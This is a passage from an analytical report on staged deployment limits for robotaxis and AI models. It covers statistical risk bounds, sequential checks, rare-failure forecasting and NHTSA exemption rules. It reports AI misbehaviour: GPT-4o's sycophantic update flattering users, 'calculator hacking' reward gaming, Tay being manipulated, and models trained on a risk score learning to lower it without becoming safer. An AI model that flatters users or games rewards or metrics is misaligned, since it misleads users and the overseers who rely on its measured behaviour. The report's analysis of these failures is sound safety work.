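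This is a lot of confidence after very little driving, but the assessor began 92% sure that there would never be a mishap and ended 95% sure that there would be none in the next stage. If the assessor starts with less confidence, the stages must grow more slowly. To keep the same 5% limit on risk, an assessor who starts at 82% can allow a next stage no longer than all the driving so far, and one who starts at 50% can allow only a fifth of that. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that if the next stage is to be much larger than the driving record so far, most of the confidence must predate that record.

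To set a cap on vehicles, a regulator has to convert this allowance from miles into time. If the fleet stays the same size, two months without a mishap cover the next ten. If it grows by the same number of vehicles each month, a year without a mishap covers only about another year and a half, because the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. A sudden expansion uses up the allowance fastest. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which would cover the same fleet for another ten years. Once the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, that record covers only ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the figure above 15 months.

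Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles such as heavy trucks in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and a backup system might have no faults. A faultless system isn't plausible for a robotaxi in city traffic, so for such vehicles they substitute a belief that the accident rate is very low. This works as long as a rate that low would add almost nothing to the risk. In their example, with one accident per 100 million kilometres, that holds for about the first million kilometres. Zoox's 105 vehicles would cover that distance in about six weeks at the mileage assumed earlier.

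Frequent software updates would probably undermine the method before then, because it assumes that the next stage resembles the last. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that counts driving from before an update as evidence for the new version, if the assessor has reason to think the update was an improvement. A regulator would need a dated log of every change to the software, the service area and the hours of operation, and evidence that each update did no harm. Driving without mishaps in summer is weak evidence of safety in winter. The regulator would also have to define a mishap in advance, since a single one removes all the confidence the method has built up, and a company would have a strong incentive to dispute whether an incident counted.

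### Checking the data more than once

Any staged plan involves repeated checks, which produce more false alarms than a single check. If the 2,500 vehicles from the last section crash at the human rate, they will have about 64 injury crashes a year, or 16 a quarter. A regulator who checks once, at the end of the year, can halt the deployment at 78 crashes with only a 5% risk of halting a fleet that is as safe as human drivers.

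Now suppose the regulator checks every quarter and applies a 5% standard each time. Over four checks, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 12%. It stays below 20% because each check includes the crashes from earlier ones, so the same bad luck tends to show up repeatedly. With ten checks, the risk is about 17%. If the checks never stopped, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

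A stopping boundary corrects this by setting the thresholds for all the checks together, so that the overall risk of a false alarm is 5%. Of the two best-known boundaries, Pocock's has the same false-alarm risk at every check, about 1.9% when there are four. O'Brien and Fleming's halts the deployment if crashes exceed the expected number by a fixed amount, here about 14, at any check. The table gives the number of crashes that would halt the deployment, using the same normal approximation as before.

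| Time of check | Crashes expected at the human rate | Halt at: no correction | Halt at: Pocock | Halt at: O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 23 | 25 | 30 |
| 6 months | 32 | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| 9 months | 48 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| 12 months | 64 | 78 | 81 | 78 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary barely weakens the final test, so clinical researchers often prefer it, but it is slower to detect a bad product. A fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers would cross Pocock's threshold at the first check about nine times in ten, but the O'Brien–Fleming threshold only about two times in three. If the cap exists mainly to limit harm, the regulator should probably accept a slightly weaker final test in return for an earlier warning.

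Repeated checks can also favour an unsafe product. If a company may apply for a higher cap whenever it likes, it can watch its own crash count every day and apply after a lucky run, so each day gives it another chance to pass. A boundary for raising the cap prevents this only if the checks happen when the regulator planned them, and keeping to that schedule is the part of the scheme most likely to fail. Regulators who use sequential tests to monitor new vaccines also need to plan ahead. For a vehicle fleet, the regulator would want the dates and thresholds in writing before the first data arrive. It would also have to find out how late crash reports tend to be, because missing reports make the most recent months look safer than they were.

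### Setting each stage from a budget for harm

A stopping boundary determines when to halt a deployment but not how large the next stage should be. Software companies regularly have to choose that size, because they usually release a new feature to a small random share of users and then increase the share. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that calculates each increase.

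The company first chooses a budget, which is the most total harm it will accept, and a tolerance, which is the acceptable probability of exceeding that budget. Harm means any loss on a measure the company cares about, compared with how the same users would have fared without the feature. The company also needs to know how many users are available at each stage and to have an initial estimate, however vague, of how users will fare with and without the feature.

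After each stage, the algorithm compares users who got the feature with users who did not, and updates its estimates of the feature's effect and of the harm so far. It then picks the largest group for the next stage that satisfies:

expected total harm + z × uncertainty about that total ≤ budget

The value of z depends on the tolerance. Spreading a 5% tolerance evenly over ten stages leaves about 0.5% for each, which makes z about 2.57. Both the expected harm and the uncertainty depend on the size of the group, so a feature that looks harmless can still be limited to a small group if little is known about it. The group never exceeds half the users, since an even split gives the most precise comparison. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the feature at that stage.

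Li and colleagues tested this on simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 points and a very vague initial estimate. With those settings, their formula gives a first group of 13 users. If those 13 fare about as well as everyone else, the second group can be around 200. They simulated 5,000 releases for each of several patterns of outcomes, and the algorithm exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, against the 5% allowed. They also applied it to summary figures from a six-stage release at LinkedIn. When the algorithm held back some of the budget for later stages, its schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's staff had chosen by judgement.

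The algorithm failed in the one simulation where the feature's effect got steadily worse, because it kept choosing groups based on earlier, milder results. A regulator could look for such a decline by requiring separate results for each stage, instead of a running average that hides it. The random comparison group helps here because it provides a fresh baseline at every stage, which the vehicle calculations in the last section lacked.

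Rare harms are a bigger obstacle to using such a rule for safety. The jump from 13 users to 200 makes sense if each user provides a useful measurement, such as time spent on a site. But if the harm is an injury to one user in 10,000, 13 unharmed users provide almost no evidence about the risk. If the company estimates the variation between users from that first group, it will find none, and the formula will treat the feature as free of risk. Li and colleagues extend their method to other kinds of outcome, but their tests did not include harms this rare. For those, a regulator would do better to set the budget in expected harms and use an upper bound on the event rate, such as the one given by the rule of three.

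Stages can also widen the conditions of use instead of the number of users. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, divided a month of recorded human driving into 16 groups of routes and eight times of day. Their method allows a test only where the estimated risk, with an allowance for uncertainty, is below a limit, so riskier routes and hours open up as the estimates improve. It then picks the permitted conditions expected to yield the most information. In simulation, this method took 100 test deployments to reach an accuracy similar to what random selection reached in 564. They warned that testing in selected conditions produces "local confidence", which may not extend to the conditions left out. Before opening a new area, a regulator should therefore give more weight to how much of the record comes from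 similar conditions than to the record's total size.

### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses an extreme-value method to get more information from a small test of an AI model. Each question has some probability of producing a dangerous answer, and the method uses the test results to forecast that probability for the riskiest question in a large deployment.

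The method converts p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The method fits a line to the scores of the ten riskiest test questions and extends it to the size of the deployment.

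Let p be the riskiest question's chance of getting a dangerous answer. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose p is 1 in 10 million for 100 questions and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 questions. The factor is then about 0.71. If the trend continues, p is roughly 1 in 3,700 for 10,000 questions, 1 in 360 for 100,000 and 1 in 66 for a million.

The study tested this on questions seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the probability of a dangerous answer to the riskiest question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about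 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method, and an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model too widely. The study also used 1,000 questions to forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer in up to 500,000, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

Another AI model wrote all of those test questions by following a fixed set of prompts. Real users' questions are more varied, and the forecasts were less reliable on them in a follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The study used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations, and forecast the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. In one example, which the researchers chose because the error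 was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the simulated deployment had only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test contains the kinds of question that will be riskiest in deployment. The second is harder to check. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line described the ordinary prompts accurately but did not reflect the attacks. A better curve would not have helped, because the test held no information about them.

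Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by about three on the toxic prompts. But it creates a new problem for regulators, because a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking such models with measurements not used in training.

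Other recent work improves the data that go into the forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to AI models. It steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering, so measuring the probability of a harmful answer to a single question takes much less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own estimates of such probabilities in the extreme-value method. More precise probabilities would make the line more accurate, but they would not reveal kinds of questions missing from the test.

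OpenAI has tried to make the test questions realistic by taking them from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one model, removed the model's last reply and had the next model write a new one. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, to predict how often each would occur after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates. Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the researchers predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

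Even so, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for one way the model games its training rewards. It occurred in 35 cases per 100,000, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved, and a smaller part to changes in what users asked.

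Replaying conversations also cannot detect the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues put the limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution as events become rarer. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that limit would occur about 3,000 times a day. A developer could use replayed conversations to estimate common failures and the extreme-value method for rarer ones, but would still depend on earlier users having asked the kinds of question that expose those failures.

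A staged release can test that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. A regulator could require the developer to file a forecast before each stage starts, then compare that forecast with the riskiest questions users asked. If the forecasts for the first few stages were too low, the regulator would have a reason to keep the cap where it was, even if no serious harm had occurred.

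## What a limited deployment can miss

Early use often differs from later use because companies choose their first users and cities carefully, and because the product and its surroundings change as it spreads. The calculations so far assume that the two are similar. When they aren't, a clean early record is weaker evidence than the rule of three implies, and more use under the same conditions may not strengthen that evidence.

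### Chosen users and places

A product's overall event rate is an average of its rates in different conditions, weighted by exposure to each. Suppose a vehicle crashes once per million miles on slow streets and ten times per million on fast roads. A pilot with 5% of its miles on fast roads would average 1.45 crashes per million miles. A general service with half its miles on fast roads would average 5.5.

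A clean record can mislead in the same way. If the pilot covers 5 million miles without a crash, the upper bound is 0.6 crashes per million miles. But only 250,000 of those miles are on fast roads, so the bound for fast roads alone is 12 crashes per million miles.

Zoox's driverless vehicles had a fault of this type in 2025. After an incident that April, the company paused all of them and used simulation to establish that the fault could occur only above 40 mph, according to NHTSA (2025). Driving only in slower areas would therefore not have revealed it. Zoox then resumed service in areas with lower speeds and kept the vehicles off faster routes in Las Vegas.

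Even a very large record can have such gaps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault that could make Waymo's cars slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and the flood swept it away. Waymo had by then passed 200 million driverless miles, presumably very few of them through floods. According to NHTSA (2026), the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as a stopgap. Avoiding floods protects people, but it also means the fleet produces no evidence about how its cars would handle one.

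### Clustering within a few organisations

Interactions within one organisation tend to be alike, because the same staff use the product for the same tasks. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-organisation correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two results from the same organisation are no more alike than two from different ones, and 1 if they are always identical.

Suppose each organisation contributes m interactions, and each result has variance σ². If the results were independent, the variance of their total would be mσ². Correlation adds m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m results is correlated with the m − 1 others. Dividing the larger variance by the smaller gives the design effect:

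design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of interactions by the design effect gives the number of independent interactions that would carry the same information. OpenAI's preview of its GPT-5.6 model had 20 partners. If 20 organisations share a million interactions equally, m is 50,000. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 501, so the million interactions carry as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. In the table, the correlation stays at 0.01 and the other values vary.

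| Organisations | Interactions in each | Total interactions | Design effect | Equivalent independent interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 11 | 1,820 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 1 million | 501 | 1,996 |
| 20 | 500,000 | 10 million | 5,001 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1 million | 51 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 11 | 91,000 |

If the correlation between interactions within the same organisation is 0.01, twenty organisations can never provide more information than 20/0.01, or 2,000, independent interactions would, however heavily they use the product. Their first 20,000 interactions provide about nine-tenths of that.

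For a rare failure, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the risk is very uneven. Suppose a model fails in 1% of interactions at one organisation in 100, perhaps because of unusual software there, and never fails anywhere else. The correlation is then about 0.01 and the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a million independent interactions would produce about 100 failures. But 20 organisations chosen at random have an 82% chance (0.99^20) of including none of the affected ones, in which case their million interactions will produce no failures. Two thousand independent interactions would have the same 82% chance of producing none. If the million interactions produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1.5 per 1,000, instead of the 3 per million it would be if they were independent.

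Nobody knows the correlation beforehand. Twenty organisations are too few to estimate it well, and if none of them has had a failure, it can't be estimated at all.

### Delayed harms and the GPT-4o update

If a harm takes six months to develop, only people who have used the product for at least that long count as exposure. Suppose 10,000 people join a trial at a steady pace over a year. By the end, about 5,000 of them have used the product for long enough, so the upper bound on the harm's rate is twice what it would be if all 10,000 counted. For a harm that takes a year, almost nobody counts, and recruiting another 100,000 people in the last month would not help. This is one reason doctors have discovered some drug harms only years after approval.

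Delayed effects were part of the problem when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy being told that a plan is brilliant and regret the plan only after carrying it out.

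OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

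Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations of personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

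In the fourth test, experienced staff talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. The numbers were good, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, at a time when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

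A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. People tend to approve of flattery, so the harm appeared in the ratings as an improvement. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings it later used to evaluate it. The conversations in the small test probably contained evidence of the harm, but OpenAI was looking at totals. A few testers who read the model's replies came closer to the truth than the A/B test did.

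OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking a launch over a behavioural problem even when the A/B test results look good. The commitment matters more, because the next problem may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

### Harms that appear only at scale

In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before going ahead. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around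 Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, more than a thousand cars stopped, and 60 stayed stuck until someone removed them.

A backlog like this forms only above a certain number of cars. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour together, and each car sends four requests an hour during a blackout. With 250 cars, the workers get 1,000 requests an hour and can keep up. With 1,000 cars, they get 4,000, and the backlog grows by 2,800 every hour. The company could hire more workers as it adds cars, but if it bases staffing on ordinary days, it will have too few when every car needs help at once.

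Some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. Someone might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The number of pairs of cars that could meet grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, from 4,950 pairs for 100 cars to 499,500 for 1,000, so a small fleet spread across a city might never produce such a blockage.

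### Misuse, updates and missing reports

People who intend to abuse a product are unlikely to be among its first users. A company may vet those users and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Attackers also have less to gain while few people use the product, and they can wait until a test is over. After general release, one person can find a method of attack and publish it, so the rate of abuse can rise suddenly. Microsoft ran user studies of its chatbot Tay before putting it on Twitter in March 2016, but withdrew it within a day because a group of users had got it to post racist messages.

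Evidence from earlier use may no longer hold after an update. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told federal officials in 2026 that first responders were seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon" in Waymo's cars, Jalopnik reported. Frequent updates also make slow harms harder to trace. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, a harm that took six months to develop would span two or three versions, and investigators would struggle to tell which one had caused it.

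Missing reports weaken the evidence more predictably. If only a share d of harms reaches the regulator, a record with no reports gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. If one harm in ten is reported, the bound is ten times higher. The regulator rarely knows d, and the worst harms may be the most likely to go unreported. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal noted in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla's automated crash reporting receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

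The senators also complained that NHTSA's crash reports leave out incidents without a crash. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in those reports.

### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about this type of incident. The agency had found "a clear pattern" of the vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison, the agency's administrator, wrote that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". Morrison asked the developers to meet the agency by the end of the month and present solutions.

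The letter named no company and gave no count of incidents, so nobody outside the agency could use it to calculate an incident rate. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the obvious target. Waymo by then ran driverless cars in 11 US cities. NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation.

San Francisco's firefighters had described the same problem three years earlier, when the fleets were much smaller. By August 2023 they had filed 55 written reports about cars from Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The cars had blocked fire stations, driven into fire scenes and run over hoses. Most reports dated from after May, when the companies were increasing their activity, according to Mission Local (2023). The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in a year, which Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023)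 called "likely a fraction" of the total in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*. They asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let the fleets grow in steps that depended on performance.

Three days later the commission allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. Tumlin, Chang and Hillis (2023) objected for the city's transport and planning agencies in *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144*. They wrote that the companies had no duty to report such incidents or even track them, so the city depended on "happenstance reports" from residents and its own workers. Several commissioners had said they voted for the expansion because the companies met the existing rules, but those rules set no standard for how well the cars had to perform on the road.

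The city was a party to the dispute, and a count of 600 complaints does not show how often problems occurred. The companies disclosed their fleet sizes only at the hearing, so the city could not easily have told whether the cars were getting worse or just more numerous. But 55 reports from firefighters were ample evidence that the problem existed. The small fleets had revealed it, and the regulator had no rule tying the number of cars allowed to that evidence.

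The case of Zoox went better. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox wrote, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and there were no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters put out cones. Nobody was hurt. Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*, placed the fire in Las Vegas.

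Zoox told NHTSA about the event five days later, as an earlier exemption for demonstration rides required. It searched its records for similar events and found none. On 7 July its safety committee decided to recall the software on all 105 vehicles, and on 15 July the company released a fix to the whole fleet, according to its amended filing with NHTSA. The committee made its decision the day before Morrison's letter, although Carrier Management described the recall as following the letter. However, Zoox had been discussing the event with NHTSA since late June, and its duty to report ensured that the agency knew about it.

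A fault that affected every vehicle was found in a fleet of 105, without an injury, and the company fixed it in 25 days. A small deployment is supposed to reveal faults this way, but here it took some luck. The recall covered software in use since 23 April. At the 50,000 miles a year assumed earlier, the fleet would have driven about 830,000 miles between then and the fire. Even if a vehicle enters a scene like this once every 830,000 miles on average, the fleet had more than a one-in-three chance of not entering one in that period. The true frequency is still very uncertain because there has been only one event, and the 95% range runs from about one in 150,000 miles to one in 33 million.

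Both cases suggest that small fleets are better for discovering a type of failure than for measuring how often it happens, and one event can be enough to discover it if engineers can trace the cause. Zoox also had less to learn, because San Francisco's firefighters had reported in 2023 that other companies' cars were driving into fire scenes. Larger fleets still reveal new types of failure. Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over their behaviour in construction zones, and a Carnegie Mellon expert quoted in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* expects companies to find more unusual cases as they grow.

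### What regulators can repair

Mandatory reporting is probably the easiest fix. Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect data on mileage, fleet sizes and incidents that don't involve a crash, such as interference with emergency vehicles. With those figures, San Francisco could have calculated an incident rate in 2023. But a company cannot report what its own systems fail to record, so firefighters and the public also need a way to report directly to the regulator.

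Random allocation stops a company from choosing its most favourable users. To deal with clustering as well, it has to apply to many organisations instead of individual interactions. It does not help if a company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did, and it only covers people who are willing to take part.

Requiring a variety of sites reduces the problem of companies choosing where to deploy, but it also requires more driving. A fleet needs 300,000 miles without a crash to bring the upper bound on its crash rate down to one per 100,000 miles. If the bound has to hold separately in each of ten types of condition, the fleet needs 3 million miles. A cap low enough to limit harm may not allow that much driving, particularly if some of the conditions are rare, such as blizzards.

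Stress tests can cover conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Some tests of scale don't need a large fleet. A company with 250 cars could send its remote workers 4,000 simulated requests an hour and see whether they keep up. The pass mark could be 30 seconds, the time within which California's new rules require companies to answer first responders' calls. AI companies can hire testers to attempt the misuse that early users don't. But testers can only try what they think of, and they are few compared with the people who will look for weaknesses after release.

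Updates are harder to deal with. A company could keep a random part of its fleet on the old version for a while, which would show whether a common problem had become worse. But neither group would drive far enough before the next update to show whether a rare problem had. These measures also can't make a slow harm appear sooner. If a regulator wants to know what two years of daily conversation with a chatbot does to people, some people have to use it daily for two years, and the company has to keep the chatbot much the same throughout.

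## Limits on the number of driverless vehicles

No US federal law limits how many cars a company may run without a human driver. The federal cap of 2,500 applies only to vehicles that do not meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags. Waymo installs its driving system in conventional cars with steering wheels and pedals, which need no exemption, so the cap does not apply to them. Its recall over construction zones alone covered 3,900 cars. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so they needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

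A company with untested software can therefore avoid the cap by putting it in an ordinary car, while a company with a long safety record would face the cap as soon as it built a car that did not meet the standards.

### How a manufacturer gets an exemption

The law (49 U.S.C. 30113) and its implementing regulations (Part 555) offer four grounds for an exemption. A manufacturer that builds no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can apply on the ground of economic hardship if it has tried in good faith to comply, and that exemption can last three years. The 2,500-vehicle limit applies only to the other three grounds, which cover new safety features, low-emission vehicles and vehicles that are at least as safe overall as compliant ones. Developers of driverless vehicles have typically relied on one of these three, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*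 (2026).

Zoox applied on the last of these grounds, overall safety. An applicant on this ground must compare its vehicle in detail with one that meets the standards. It must list each requirement the vehicle fails, report tests that show how far the vehicle falls short, and describe any features that make up for the difference. It must also explain why compliance would prevent it from selling the vehicle and why an exemption would serve the public interest, and state whether it intends to comply once the exemption ends. The public can comment before NHTSA decides.

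Congress set the limit by law in 1972, when manufacturers seeking exemptions presumably planned to sell their cars to drivers. The limit still applies to vehicles "sold", but Zoox sells rides and keeps its vehicles. NHTSA interprets the limit to include vehicles that a manufacturer builds and operates commercially. If only vehicles actually sold counted, a robotaxi company might never use any of its allowance.

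An exemption can outlast its time limit. If a manufacturer files a proper application for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption expires, the exemption remains in effect until NHTSA decides on the application.

### Equipment and driving

NHTSA judges the exempt vehicle's overall safety by comparing it with a vehicle that meets every federal standard, but none of those standards covers how well a vehicle drives itself. The agency only began work on such a standard in March 2026. A robotaxi with a steering wheel could regularly run red lights and still comply with every existing standard, although NHTSA could treat the behaviour as a defect and seek a recall.

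This gives NHTSA little basis for refusing an exemption because a vehicle doesn't drive well enough. It can consider driving when it decides whether an exemption would serve the public interest, and it can attach conditions. But its guidance, which requires the comparison of equipment, only suggests that applicants supply information about the driving system, such as how far it has driven, any deaths or injuries it has been involved in, and the company's thresholds for deciding that it is safe enough.

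An exemption is weak evidence that a vehicle drives safely. The cap is oddly designed as a test of the software, because a company does not have to pass a driving test to enter the programme and no set result lets it leave. Much of what the public learns about how the vehicles drive will depend on the conditions NHTSA attaches to the exemption.

### The Zoox grant

Zoox asked for and received the maximum the law allows on the legal ground it chose, which is two years and up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, according to NHTSA (2026). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. At the same time, NHTSA changed its rules so that an exemption could cover vehicles built before it took effect, including robotaxis that a company already had.

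The limit is about 24 times the size of the fleet Zoox had in July, so for now the grant's conditions probably restrict the company more than the limit does. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary of the grant by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists several conditions: trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.

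Zoox must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations each month. After an incident, it must send crash data, video and any police report by a fixed deadline. Disengagements are a poor measure of safety for the reasons given earlier, but a monthly list of lane departures could reveal a type of fault before it injures anyone. NHTSA has said it wants the data partly to help write a national standard for driverless vehicles.

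NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke Zoox's permission to operate. If it identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order every vehicle to stop, a power that the D.C. bill would have given to the city.

Most of these details belong in the Operational Authorization, which NHTSA can update without reopening the exemption. In the past, NHTSA seldom attached terms to an exemption, and any terms it did attach stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. This practice suited a car with an unusual headlamp better than one whose software changes every few months.

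Adjustable terms also make approval faster, because NHTSA can assess what the vehicle does now without writing terms for everything it might do later. The agency gives the example of a small, low-speed service in one area that may expand over time to "entirely different capabilities". In principle, the same 2,500 vehicles could start on slow streets in good weather and later drive on motorways in the rain.

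Opening up conditions in this order is sensible, and it resembles the method of Arief and colleagues, which permits riskier routes as the evidence improves. Their method has a rule for when to do so, but NHTSA's guidance sets no mileage or crash rate that would justify wider operation. NHTSA publishes each new authorisation, so outsiders will at least be able to compare the dates when the terms loosened with Zoox's crash reports.

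### How the cap could disappear

NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. In July 2026 it announced that once it had finished, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". The table compares its plans with the eight standards from which Zoox has a partial exemption. It draws on NHTSA's descriptions of the plans and the notice on its framework.

| Standard | Subject | Change to the standard, as of July 2026 |
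|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Planned |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| 201 | Protection from impact with the interior | Planned |
| 205 | Glazing | Not among the announced changes |
| 208 | Crash protection for occupants | Planned |

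Many of the changes are hard to object to. A vehicle with no driver does not need a wiper to clear the driver's view, and the proposals would exclude driverless vehicles without manual controls from standards 103 and 104. If NHTSA completes all of the changes and also deals with glazing, a vehicle like Zoox's could comply with the standards, and its manufacturer could build as many as it wanted.

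The cap would then disappear because the equipment rules had changed, regardless of the vehicles' driving record. In September 2026 NHTSA was hoping to finish these changes "in the coming months". The driving standard will probably take much longer. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for it, and federal law requires any such standard to be objective, with a test that manufacturers can run themselves. Such a test is easier to write for a brake than for a left turn across traffic. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving that relies partly on a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. Such an argument will likely be difficult to turn into an objective test.

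For some years, there may be neither a cap nor a driving standard. Vehicles built under the exemption would remain subject to its terms for life, but those built later to the new standards would not. NHTSA would still receive crash reports under a general order that covers all companies with driverless vehicles. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes from mid-June to the end of 2025, and by July 2026 its follow-up had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. These figures also include driver-assistance systems. The order would not replace Zoox's monthly reports of events less serious than a crash.

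### Tesla's Cybercab

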